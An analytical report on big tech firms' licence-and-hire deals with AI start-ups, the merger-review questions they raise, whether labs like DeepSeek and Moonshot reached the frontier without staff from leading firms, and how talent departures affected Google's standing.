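When a large firm wants to rehire people who have since founded a company, it usually also wants several of their colleagues and the company's software. It could buy the company, but since 2024 Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have all instead made deals to license a startup's software and hire some of its staff. Google rehired Noam Shazeer from Character.AI through such a deal. US competition officials suspect that some firms choose these deals to avoid merger review.

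### How the deal works

Suppose a start-up with 100 employees has raised $400 million from investors but can't raise the further $1 billion it needs for chips (these numbers are invented). A large firm offers $600 million for a non-exclusive licence. The large firm may use the start-up's models and code, but the start-up still owns them and can license them to anyone else. The start-up keeps $100 million to stay in business and distributes $500 million to the investors, founders and any employees who own its shares. The founders and 70 of the staff resign and join the large firm, which gives them new shares that vest over several years. The other 30 people keep the company's name and product, and need a new chief executive.

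The licence also solves a legal problem. If the large firm hired 70 people from a start-up without one, they could hardly do the same work without using the start-up's trade secrets, and the start-up could sue. A licence lets them keep using the same code. CCIA (2026), a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon, told US regulators that the start-up typically also releases the employees from their contracts and any non-compete clauses.

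Founders sometimes stay behind when a large firm recruits their staff. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the software that the start-up Poolside used to build its AI models. TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* reports that Nvidia offered jobs to 109 of the staff, while the three founders stayed and planned to pass the $6 billion to their investors. Nvidia also invested $1 billion in the remaining company. Poolside's chief executive had said that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers worked on its latest model, so Nvidia may have made offers to nearly all of them.

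### Why merger rules may not apply

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, firms must report large purchases of voting shares or assets to the US government and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. In 2024 the reporting threshold was $119.5 million. Google reportedly paid more than 20 times that in the Character.AI deal, but a payment counts towards the threshold only if it buys shares or assets. The FTC's staff have long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, because the owner can still use the technology and license it to others, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Substance Over Form* (2026). CCIA argues that employees aren't assets either. It cites a clause in a 1914 law under which human labour is not a commodity. Congress wrote the clause to protect trade unions from antitrust suits.

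If firms arrange a deal to avoid filing, officials can ignore its form and judge its substance under the reporting rules. The FTC relied on this in July 2026, when the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences and the seller of a company it had bought agreed to pay a combined $12 million. Edwards had paid $115 million up front for the company, a heart valve developer, which was just under the reporting threshold, and had deferred further payments.

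Mayer Brown reads that case as a warning to firms that license and hire. But Edwards had plainly bought a company, and the dispute was about how to count the price. In a licence-and-hire deal, officials would have to show that a purchase had happened. CCIA says that combining two arrangements doesn't make them reportable if neither has to be reported on its own.

Firms can also choose a licence for ordinary reasons. They can complete the deal in days, and they don't take over the start-up's debts or lawsuits.

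### Character.AI after Google

Google's deal with Character.AI in August 2024 was worth a reported $2.7 billion. Investors, who had valued the company at $1 billion the year before, received about two and a half times that for their shares. Shazeer, one of the largest shareholders, made hundreds of millions of dollars, The Wall Street Journal reported. He and his co-founder Daniel De Freitas went back to Google with about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees.

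Shazeer stayed for 22 months. If Google had paid only for him, that would be about $120 million a month. But it also got De Freitas, the other researchers and the licence, which it still has.

Character.AI soon faced lawsuits from families who said its chatbots had harmed their children. The first concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had sexualised conversations with a chatbot before he died by suicide. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Character.AI had settled several of these cases. Google had never bought Character.AI, but the form of their deal did not prevent the families from suing Google too.

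In September 2026 Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its chief technology officer, and many of his technical staff went with him. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October. Its new chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. Much like Google two years earlier, Disney gained a leader, part of his team and a licence, but it paid less than a hundredth as much for the licence.

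The rest went to auction, and on 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform, including the brand, the apps and the AI models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid was cash and that state regulators were objecting to the sale. Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) reports that a New York investment fund had set up the buying company only weeks earlier, and that a Delaware court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

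The difference between the 2024 price of $2.7 billion and Disney's $20 million auction price reflects more than the value of the staff who left in 2024. Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, compares the two prices and calls deals of this kind a disaster. But the auction price also reflects the deaths of minors, the lawsuits and investigations that followed, and the loss of a second group of staff to Disney. Any buyer also knew that Google and Disney could keep using technology they had licensed. We would need the company's value just before and just after the 2024 deal to calculate what the departures cost it, and its shares had no market price.

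### Who stayed, and what became of the start-ups

Most of the prices below come from press reports, and they don't all cover the same things. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. The shares Meta bought carried no votes, so they also fell outside the reporting rules. Nvidia reportedly took on Essential AI's team, and accounts of the deal mention no licence.

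| Deal | Date | Reported price | Leader hired | What became of the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman; at Microsoft in late 2025 | Turned from its chatbot to selling AI to businesses |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | About $330 million | David Luan; reportedly left in early 2026 | Kept a small team and gave up training large general models |
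| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer; left in June 2026 | Bankrupt in October 2026 |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | Alexandr Wang; at Meta in late 2025 | Lost business from large customers and cut 14% of its staff |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan; at Google in late 2025 | Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, bought it within days |
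| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion to $20 billion | Jonathan Ross; at Nvidia in March 2026 | Independent; valued at $3.5 billion in August 2026 |
| Nvidia and Essential AI | June 2026 | Not disclosed | Ashish Vaswani; joined in June 2026 | Its team moved to Nvidia |

Five of these seven leaders had worked at Google: Suleyman, Luan, Shazeer, Ross and Vaswani. Only Shazeer went back. The deals have mostly moved Google's former staff to its competitors from companies they ran after leaving Google.

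Of the three leaders hired in 2024, two, Shazeer and Luan, had left their new employers within two years. The later deals are too recent for the same comparison, and the last firm evidence for several of the leaders is already a year old. CCIA says these deals have an advantage over ordinary acquisitions, after which employees tend to leave sooner. It cites a study of biotechnology which found that inventors were 20% more likely to leave if their start-ups had been taken over. CCIA may be right, but Shazeer's and Luan's departures don't support its case.

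The employees who stay behind may get little even when the price is high. At Windsurf, which made a coding assistant, some recent employees reportedly stood to get nothing from the $2.4 billion because their shares had not vested. Cognition gave them a share of the proceeds when it bought the company a few days later. If such cases become common, start-ups will find it harder to recruit with shares, because employees will suspect that the founders may leave without them.

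### What competition authorities have decided

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, has gone furthest in judging deals by their substance rather than their form. In July 2024 it opened an inquiry into Microsoft and Inflection, which had built a chatbot called Pi, after Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including Suleyman and another co-founder, Karén Simonyan. The CMA published its reasoning that autumn.

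The test for a merger in British law is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct. An enterprise means the activities of a business, whoever legally owns it. In its decision on *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that the team and its know-how, together with the licence, let Microsoft continue Inflection's plans for consumer products, so the CMA could review the deal as a merger. It added that hiring a team with relevant know-how might be enough by itself.

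The CMA also had to show that Microsoft and Inflection together supplied at least a quarter of some product in the UK. It measured this by visits to chatbot websites and counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because Microsoft's investment gave it influence over OpenAI. Inflection added less than five percentage points to the total. A deal between two smaller firms could easily fail this test and not be reviewed, however many people moved.

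The CMA decided that it could review the deal, and cleared it on 4 September 2024. Pi was about as capable as many other chatbots, and Inflection had tried to distinguish it by its emotional intelligence. But Pi had few British users and had failed to keep new ones. Its competitors saw it as little threat and could have copied its features if customers had wanted them. No business that had considered buying Inflection's models named a feature that made them more attractive than those of better-known suppliers.

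The European Commission also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's deal was a merger. Seven member states had asked it to review the deal, but they withdrew their requests because the EU's highest court had just ruled that countries can't refer deals outside their own merger laws. The Commission then dropped the matter. Germany's competition authority said that German merger law could cover such deals, but that Inflection did too little business in Germany. According to the law firm Torys (2026), the Commission is still encouraging member states to refer deals of this kind.

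In the United States, neither the FTC nor the Justice Department appears to have brought a case against one of these deals. In March 2026 the two agencies asked for public comments on their premerger reporting rules. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) noted a rise in unreported deals that leave a firm "intact but not competitively viable", and asked whether the rules should cover them. That month the FTC's top antitrust official said such deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). In June, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that each billion-dollar deal made him "a little nervous".

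DLA Piper (2026) reported that the FTC aimed to propose new rules by the end of 2026, but the agency does not seem to have done so by early December. A rule that catches Nvidia's deal with Groq will be hard to write without also catching thousands of ordinary licences and job offers, as Davis Polk's *Antitrust agencies request public comment* (2026) points out. CCIA objects in particular to any test of whether the people hired were the "core" of a business, because firms would have to guess the answer before signing. Numerical thresholds could avoid some of that guesswork. For example, a rule could cover deals that combine a licence fee above the usual threshold with the hiring of more than half of a company's technical staff within six months, though firms would then have a reason to hire only 49%.

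The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid review, and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. TNW's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* says the department could seek fines but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. The department has also looked into Google's licence from Character.AI, according to Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*.

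### Do the deals remove rivals?

Groq is the best example for people who think so. It designs chips for inference, which means running trained models. The US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia's chief executive that Nvidia controls roughly 90% of the market for high-end data-centre graphics chips but faces more competition in inference. Groq advertised its chips as up to ten times more energy-efficient than graphics chips for running language models.

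OpenAI had been discussing using Groq's chips, but those talks ended after the deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia. Groq can still license its designs to others, but the senators argue that few will want them now that the people who would have improved them work for Nvidia. Nvidia replies that it has not acquired Groq, and a spokesperson called the deal an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers. In March 2026, Nvidia announced a processor based on Groq's designs, so keeping a competing product off the market can't have been its only aim.

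Investors valued Groq at $6.9 billion in September 2025. In August 2026, in a funding round that Nvidia joined, they valued what was left of the company at $3.5 billion. By that measure, Groq survived but lost about half its value. The new valuation may depend partly on Nvidia's continued support, however, and relying on Nvidia's money would make Groq a less convincing competitor to it.

Nvidia may also have wanted to take Essential AI's team away from AMD, a rival maker of graphics chips that had invested in the start-up and supplied it with chips. Goldman reported in *Nvidia acquires Essential AI team including Transformer coauthor Ashish Vaswani* that this was one of Nvidia's motives. This is a single report, but it describes a kind of harm that a merger review could miss, because Essential AI did not compete with Nvidia in chips. It was useful to AMD as a customer that could show others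 how well AMD's chips worked.

### Or do they rescue start-ups?

CCIA calls these deals a "soft landing" for start-ups that can't grow alone, and says that specialised teams would break up without them. The most detailed evidence for this comes from Poolside, which told its investors in a letter that it had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips, and lost the cluster because it could not close the round in time. Poolside estimated that matching the leading models in 2027 would take more than ten times the 10,000 to 20,000 chips that would have been enough before. Adept gave a similar reason in 2024, saying that it would otherwise have had to spend much of its time raising money to train models.

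Poolside wrote its letter to justify a deal that would pay its investors $6 billion, but the shortage it describes is believable because several companies that trained general-purpose models ran into the same problem. But Nvidia, which sold the chips Poolside could not afford and had already invested in it, could have kept Poolside going by lending it money or chips. That might have preserved a customer and an independent lab, though it would have been riskier for Nvidia and might only have delayed the same outcome.

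A start-up that is short of money can still be a rival worth removing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dominant chip maker thinks a struggling start-up has a one-in-ten chance of eventually taking $50 billion of its profits. Removing that risk is worth $5 billion to the chip maker, apart from any use it makes of the start-up's staff or designs. Another firm, with no chip profits to protect, might value the staff and designs at $3 billion. The dominant firm will win the bidding, although its customers would be better off if the other firm won. The start-up's investors will be glad to accept, and the start-up can truthfully say that it needed the money.

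US merger law already sets a demanding test for buying a failing competitor. The buyer must show that the competitor would probably have failed, could not have reorganised in bankruptcy, and had looked in good faith for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. Groq would have trouble meeting the first condition, because it had raised $750 million three months before Nvidia's deal. Poolside comes closer, but a failed attempt to raise $2 billion in six weeks does not show that it had looked for another buyer. Investors and Nvidia also still valued what remained of the company at $12 billion.

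Critics who say that a deal removed a rival have to show that the rival was affecting competition. Microsoft had taken over Inflection's business, but the case before the CMA failed because nobody could find customers or competitors who would miss it. Critics of the Groq deal need evidence that Nvidia was cutting prices or speeding up its own designs because of Groq, and that this pressure ended after the deal. OpenAI's abandoned talks are some evidence, since they show that a very large customer was considering a switch, but customers often negotiate with a second supplier just to get a better price from the first.

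CCIA defends the deals more generally by citing two FTC studies that found no widespread harm. Neither study can settle the matter, because one examined acquisitions from 2010 to 2019, before any of the deals in the table, and the other examined partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. The most useful evidence is probably in private emails that would show what Nvidia's executives wrote about Groq before December 2025 and whether Groq had turned down other offers. Outside researchers can't demand those emails, but the Justice Department can.

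## Can a leading lab be built without people from these firms?

A lab can get close to the frontier without hiring from the leading firms, but no such lab has taken the overall lead. DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, has come within months of the best American models with almost no staff from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, as far as public records show, although it learned a great deal from what those firms published. Moonshot, a Beijing lab whose founder worked on transformers as an intern at Google Brain, currently makes the strongest model that anyone can download.

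### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, last valued at $8 billion according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He told an interviewer that the company's V2 model was made by local people rather than returnees from abroad, and described his team as doctoral students and recent graduates of top universities. He said the world's top 50 researchers might not be in China, but "maybe we can create such people ourselves" (Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*).

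Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, compared this description with publication records. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue that records the institutions authors name in their publications, for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They found profiles for 211 and affiliations for 201. The Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre that published the study, released an update with two more papers in June 2026.

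| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Core team (credited on every paper), affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |

OpenAlex has to match names to people, and many Chinese names look identical in Latin letters. The American institutions it links to DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and Zero to Three, a charity for babies and toddlers. According to its records, Liang moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but a published profile describes a purely local background. Mix-ups like these give people foreign affiliations they never had, so DeepSeek's staff may be more local than the table suggests. The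 table probably also misses some local careers because records are missing. If the 85 authors without known affiliations in the update had all worked only in China, the share would be 65%.

Other gaps in the data could hide experience at American firms. If an engineer worked at Google but published nothing there, OpenAlex would have no record of that job. Microsoft has long had a research lab in Beijing, where a generation of China's AI researchers developed their skills, according to an opinion article in The Stanford Review. Time there could appear in OpenAlex as part of a purely Chinese career.

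The averages also combine people with very different jobs. The paper on V3, DeepSeek's December 2024 model, lists 197 authors, 47 of whom worked only on labelling data, business or compliance. The core team had more foreign experience than the rest. Half of its members with known affiliations had spent time abroad according to the first study, and perhaps two thirds according to the update. The two figures may not be quite comparable, because the update also gives a different number for the team's citations in 2025.

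But a year at a foreign university does not give a researcher experience at a frontier lab. In the first study, the 49 authors with American ties were linked to 65 institutions, mostly universities, and 31 of the 49 stayed only one year. One of the links was to Google, and none were to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Zegart and Johnston argue that these authors carried American know-how back to China, which may well be true of research methods in general. But few universities have thousands of chips, so few could have taught them to train a model at that scale.

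DeepSeek's researchers did have research experience, however. The core team had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the researchers credited in OpenAI's report on o1, its first reasoning model, though mix-ups between people with the same name may inflate DeepSeek's figure.

### Learning from papers, models and practice

DeepSeek's models are transformers, and since V2 they have also used experts, which means that each word passes through only part of the network, as in Google's Switch Transformer. Both methods were public, but the published studies of scaling laws disagreed, as DeepSeek's researchers wrote in their first paper in January 2024. They ran their own experiments and used the results to build a 67-billion-parameter model, which beat the largest Llama 2 on code, mathematics and reasoning. V2 followed in May, performed much better than the 67-billion-parameter model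 and cost 42.5% less to train.

V3 had 671 billion parameters and used 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word. Training it took about 2.8 million chip-hours, equal to 2,000 chips running for 58 days. The researchers reported that they never had to go back to an earlier saved version, and that the model recovered from every sudden jump in error.

Avoiding such failures takes tacit knowledge, which DeepSeek's team seems to have acquired by training three generations of models within a year. The widely quoted $6 million cost of V3 covers only the final training run. Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates that put the true compute costs closer to half a billion dollars. A lab can therefore make up for a lack of experienced recruits, but only if it can afford the chips it needs to gain that experience itself.

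DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, is harder to explain by what its researchers could have read. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on reasoning tasks, and described how it had trained R1 by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had no known recruit from OpenAI, but its researchers knew from o1 that a large improvement in reasoning was possible.

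Chinese labs may also have learned directly from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly copying Claude's abilities this way. China's government calls such accusations groundless, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*. If Anthropic is right, these labs depended on a leading firm's work without hiring its staff.

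American companies learn from Chinese models too. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged that it based one of its top products on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

### What Moonshot's founder took from Google

Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, and interned at Google Brain and Meta, according to Caixin Global (2026). Transformer-XL lists him as one of two equal first authors, both affiliated with Google Brain and Carnegie Mellon. Their co-authors included Quoc Le, who later helped found Discovery Loop.

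Language models at the time cut a text into segments of a few hundred words or characters and processed each one separately, so the first word of a segment had no context. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) stored the vectors from the previous segment and let the words in the new one draw on them. Each layer of the network reaches one segment further back, so ten layers with segments of 100 words can carry information across about 1,000 words.

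Reusing old vectors created a problem, because the original way of marking word positions gives the third word of every segment the same mark. Dai and colleagues solved it by encoding the distance between two words instead. Their model used context 450% longer than an ordinary transformer could.

Moonshot's first success was also with long texts. Its Kimi chatbot could handle 200,000 Chinese characters at its launch in October 2023 and 2 million early the next year. Yang's research at Google may have helped, but competitors could have started from the same research. *Transformer-XL*, a post on Google's research blog (Yang and Le, 2019), announced that the code, trained models and settings were all public.

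By then, Yang had also gained experience in China through his first company, Recurrent AI, which worked with Huawei in 2021 on a Chinese-language model that its developers billed as the first with 100 billion parameters. He founded Moonshot in 2023 with three other Tsinghua graduates, The Wire China (2025) reported. Only one of them, Wu Yuxin, is known to have worked at a leading American lab; he did computer vision research at Meta, according to Tech Buzz China (2026). Zhang Yutao came from Recurrent AI, and Tech Buzz China's *ZHOU Xinyu (周昕宇)* (2026) lists Zhou's earlier employers as Hulu, Tencent and the Chinese company Megvii. Moonshot's founders therefore had some experience from leading American firms, but none of it was in training very large language models.

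China's biggest technology companies have hired more senior people. Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of Google DeepMind, became head of foundational research for ByteDance's AI models in early 2025 (TechNode, 2025). That December, Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist (Caixin Global, 2026). Tencent hired a second former OpenAI researcher the following summer, according to a source cited by Zheng (2026). Both companies already had large AI teams and plenty of money, so it is hard to tell how much the new hires improved their models.

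Chinese firms can now hire experienced people from one another. ByteDance reportedly hired Guo Daya, a core contributor to R1, from DeepSeek in April 2026. According to *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026), his pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options.

### The gap in late 2026

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, another Beijing lab, release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open model's score on a capability index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, and the leading proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. This lag was 64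 days when Moonshot released the parameters on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

Most other estimates from 2026 are longer. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months in the first part of the year. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found in May that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind. Barry puts the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

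The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the estimate of three months is probably too low. Raschka points out that the leading labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

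### Chips and other explanations

Chinese labs also have fewer chips, so hiring people with know-how may not be enough to close the gap. American-led restrictions have kept China from buying some of the most advanced chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. Moonshot has not said what hardware it used for Kimi K3, O'Brien reported.

Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about 11 times as high. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5 scored 150. If the estimates are roughly right, Moonshot almost matched an older American model with less than a tenth of the compute. Matching a model later is easier than being the first to reach that level, because methods improve in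 the meantime and developers can learn from the older model.

But more chips don't guarantee a better model. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, can recruit freely in the United States, and hired most of Adept's team in 2024. By Raschka's measure, its open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December, almost three times the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release. Amazon may not have put its best work into a model it gives away, but the comparison suggests that chips and American experience aren't enough by themselves.

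Distillation could explain a persistent gap too, because a lab can't learn from a competitor's model until it has access to that model. A shortage of chips is also hard to separate from a shortage of know-how, since researchers gain much of their know-how by running large experiments.

### Necessary, helpful or common?

DeepSeek comes close to showing that a lab can get within months of the frontier without former employees of the leading firms. OpenAlex may have missed a few people who had worked at those firms, but it is unlikely to have missed a large group.

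People from these firms may matter more to a lab that wants to be first than to one that follows. Suppose ten research ideas look equally promising, each costs $100 million to test at full scale, and only one works. A lab that tries them in random order will spend $550 million on average. A researcher whose experience rules out five of the failures cuts that to $300 million. A competitor that waits to see which idea worked spends only $100 million, so the same researcher would save it nothing. None of the Chinese labs has led overall, although Kimi K3 topped one ranking of coding ability in July 2026, so their record doesn't yet show whether a newcomer could lead without experienced recruits.

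Experience at Google or Meta probably helped Moonshot, but its founder, Yang, might have succeeded without it. He graduated first in his class at Tsinghua, and Tang Jie, whose lab he joined there, called him the best student he had seen in years. Many of China's best students of that generation went to America for doctorates and internships, so people with such experience would be common at successful Chinese labs even if they had learned little from it.

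The lead among Chinese labs has also changed too often for a founder's time at Google to be decisive. In May 2026, CAISI called DeepSeek's V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. GLM-5.2 probably took the lead in June, when Z.ai, which Tang co-founded, released it. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 a month later.

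## What did the departures do to Google's competitive position?

The dates of the departures don't match Google's rises and falls very well. Google was still building some of the world's strongest language models after five of the transformer's eight authors left in 2021. It took the lead in autumn 2025, when only one of the eight worked there, and fell behind again in the first half of 2026, while all three of Gemini's technical leads were still in their jobs. Several of Google's best-known researchers left that summer, and in October a new Gemini model came first on a widely used index. The departures may still do harm that hasn't shown yet, since a large model takes many months to develop.

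### From leader to follower and back

Before ChatGPT, Google's two AI groups produced much of the research that other labs relied on. Google Brain developed the transformer and several of the models that followed it. DeepMind developed AlphaFold and AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In April 2022, about six months after Noam Shazeer left, Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. It was about three times the size of GPT-3 and did better on most standard tests. Google could therefore still train leading models, but it had no chatbot that the public could use.

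After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google hurried to merge its two AI groups, Brain and DeepMind, according to 刘 and 吕 (2026) in *诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走，谷歌市值一日蒸发1800亿美元*. In February 2023 the company announced a chatbot called Bard. An advertisement showed Bard giving a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell by about 8% in a day. In April Google combined the two groups under Demis Hassabis and made Jeff Dean its chief scientist. Each group had been training its own large language models, so the merger let Google devote its chips and researchers to a single family of models, Gemini, which it released that December.

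Gemini took almost two more years to reach the front. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it led the field for a time, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4*). Jerry Tworek, who had recently left OpenAI, thought Google had caught up because OpenAI stumbled. If he was right, the lead is weaker evidence about Google's staff than it seems.

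OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google in 2026, while Google mostly released its small, cheap Flash models. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised a major release for June, but the expected model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, never came out. 刘 and 吕 wrote that by July, Gemini had dropped out of the top ten on several rankings that emphasise coding and agents.

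Google recovered with four models released in seven weeks. The first was Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave it 53 points on an index of general ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google's previous large model had scored 30. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis ranked the next large version, Gemini 4 Carbon, first on the index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

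Google did regain ground, but the October ranking slightly overstates how much. Only selected users could try Argon and Carbon when they launched. Mills also noted a Bloomberg report, which Google called inaccurate, that some Google employees had found Argon disappointing in internal tests. Everyone can use the latest version, Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked it third on 18 November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In coding, one of Google's weak points all year, Neon scored 59 on a separate index of coding agents, compared with 58 for Fable 5.2, and cost less than half as much per task.

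### The summer of 2026

John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, announced in June that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic, within two days of Shazeer announcing his move to OpenAI. The AlphaFold researchers Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed Jumper.

These losses hurt DeepMind's reputation as a place to do science. They are weaker evidence of harm to Gemini, because AlphaFold isn't a language model and Google had already moved most of its creators to other work. Alphabet also kept Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that builds on AlphaFold.

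On 5 August Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and kept his role at Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice-president responsible for Gemini 4, reporting directly to Pichai. Constantin describes him as an insider with 13 years at the lab who started its deep learning team. Kavukcuoglu also led the work behind DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, and WaveNet, which generates speech.

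The handover was less abrupt than it looked. 刘 and 吕 report that Hassabis had been considering it for at least a year and had already passed much of the management of Gemini to Kavukcuoglu. The day was dramatic because Dean, Oriol Vinyals and two colleagues left that same afternoon to found Discovery Loop.

Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5% during the day and closed over 4% down, which took about $180 billion off the company's value. If investors were reacting only to the loss of the four founders, they valued each at $45 billion, which is hard to believe even with AI pay as high as it is. They had also just learned that Hassabis was stepping back, and may have taken the two announcements together as a sign that Gemini was in trouble.

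Investors apparently care about who works at Google, but they have reacted at least as strongly to late products and disappointing sales. 华尔街见闻 reported that Alphabet's shares fell 5% in mid-July, when investors heard that Google's flagship model was late and weak at coding. In October the shares dropped more than 11% in after-hours trading, after quarterly results showed slower growth in search advertising (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

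### Do the dates match?

| Period | Google's standing | Well-known departures and returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to mid-2022 | Leads in published language research; no public chatbot | Seven of the transformer's eight authors leave, five of them in 2021; Mustafa Suleyman leaves in early 2022 |
| Late 2022 to 2023 | Behind OpenAI; merges Brain and DeepMind | William Fedus and Barret Zoph leave in 2022, Llion Jones and Arthur Mensch in 2023 |
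| 2024 to autumn 2025 | Catches up, then leads with Gemini 3 | Shazeer returns in August 2024; Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou leave in 2024 |
| Early to September 2026 | Falls behind OpenAI and Anthropic | David Silver leaves early in the year, Shazeer and Jumper in June, Dean and Vinyals in August |
| October to December 2026 | First on one index in October, third in November | The summer's leavers have been gone for two to six months |

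Google fell behind in 2026 before Shazeer, Jumper and Dean left, and recovered soon afterward. This timing doesn't fit well with the idea that their departures weakened Google immediately.

The departures would take time to affect Google's models, though. A researcher's idea has to pass small experiments and then larger ones before it goes into a training run, which may last months and is followed by more testing. Dean and Vinyals left only eight weeks before Google announced Argon, so they and Shazeer probably shaped much of it. Gemini 4 therefore can't show that Google manages well without them. Models that Google starts designing after August 2026 will be a fairer test, but most won't appear until 2027.

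Allowing about a year for staffing changes to take effect also makes the earlier history fit better. Five authors left in 2021, and Google was behind by the end of 2022. Shazeer came back in August 2024, and Google led 15 months later. His return is the best evidence that one person made a difference, particularly as he led Gemini's technical work.

Shazeer's departure does not seem to have caused Google's late start. In 2022, Google had PaLM, a stronger language model than GPT-3, and the chatbot Shazeer had helped to build. Google fell behind because it did not release them, and Shazeer left for the same reason.

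If the delay between a departure and its effect is flexible, departures can also explain almost anything. Well-known researchers left Google every year from 2021 to 2026, so a weak period at any time would have come within 18 months of one of these exits. Anyone who thinks departures cause weak periods also has to explain Google's strong period in autumn 2025, which followed the 2024 exits just as closely.

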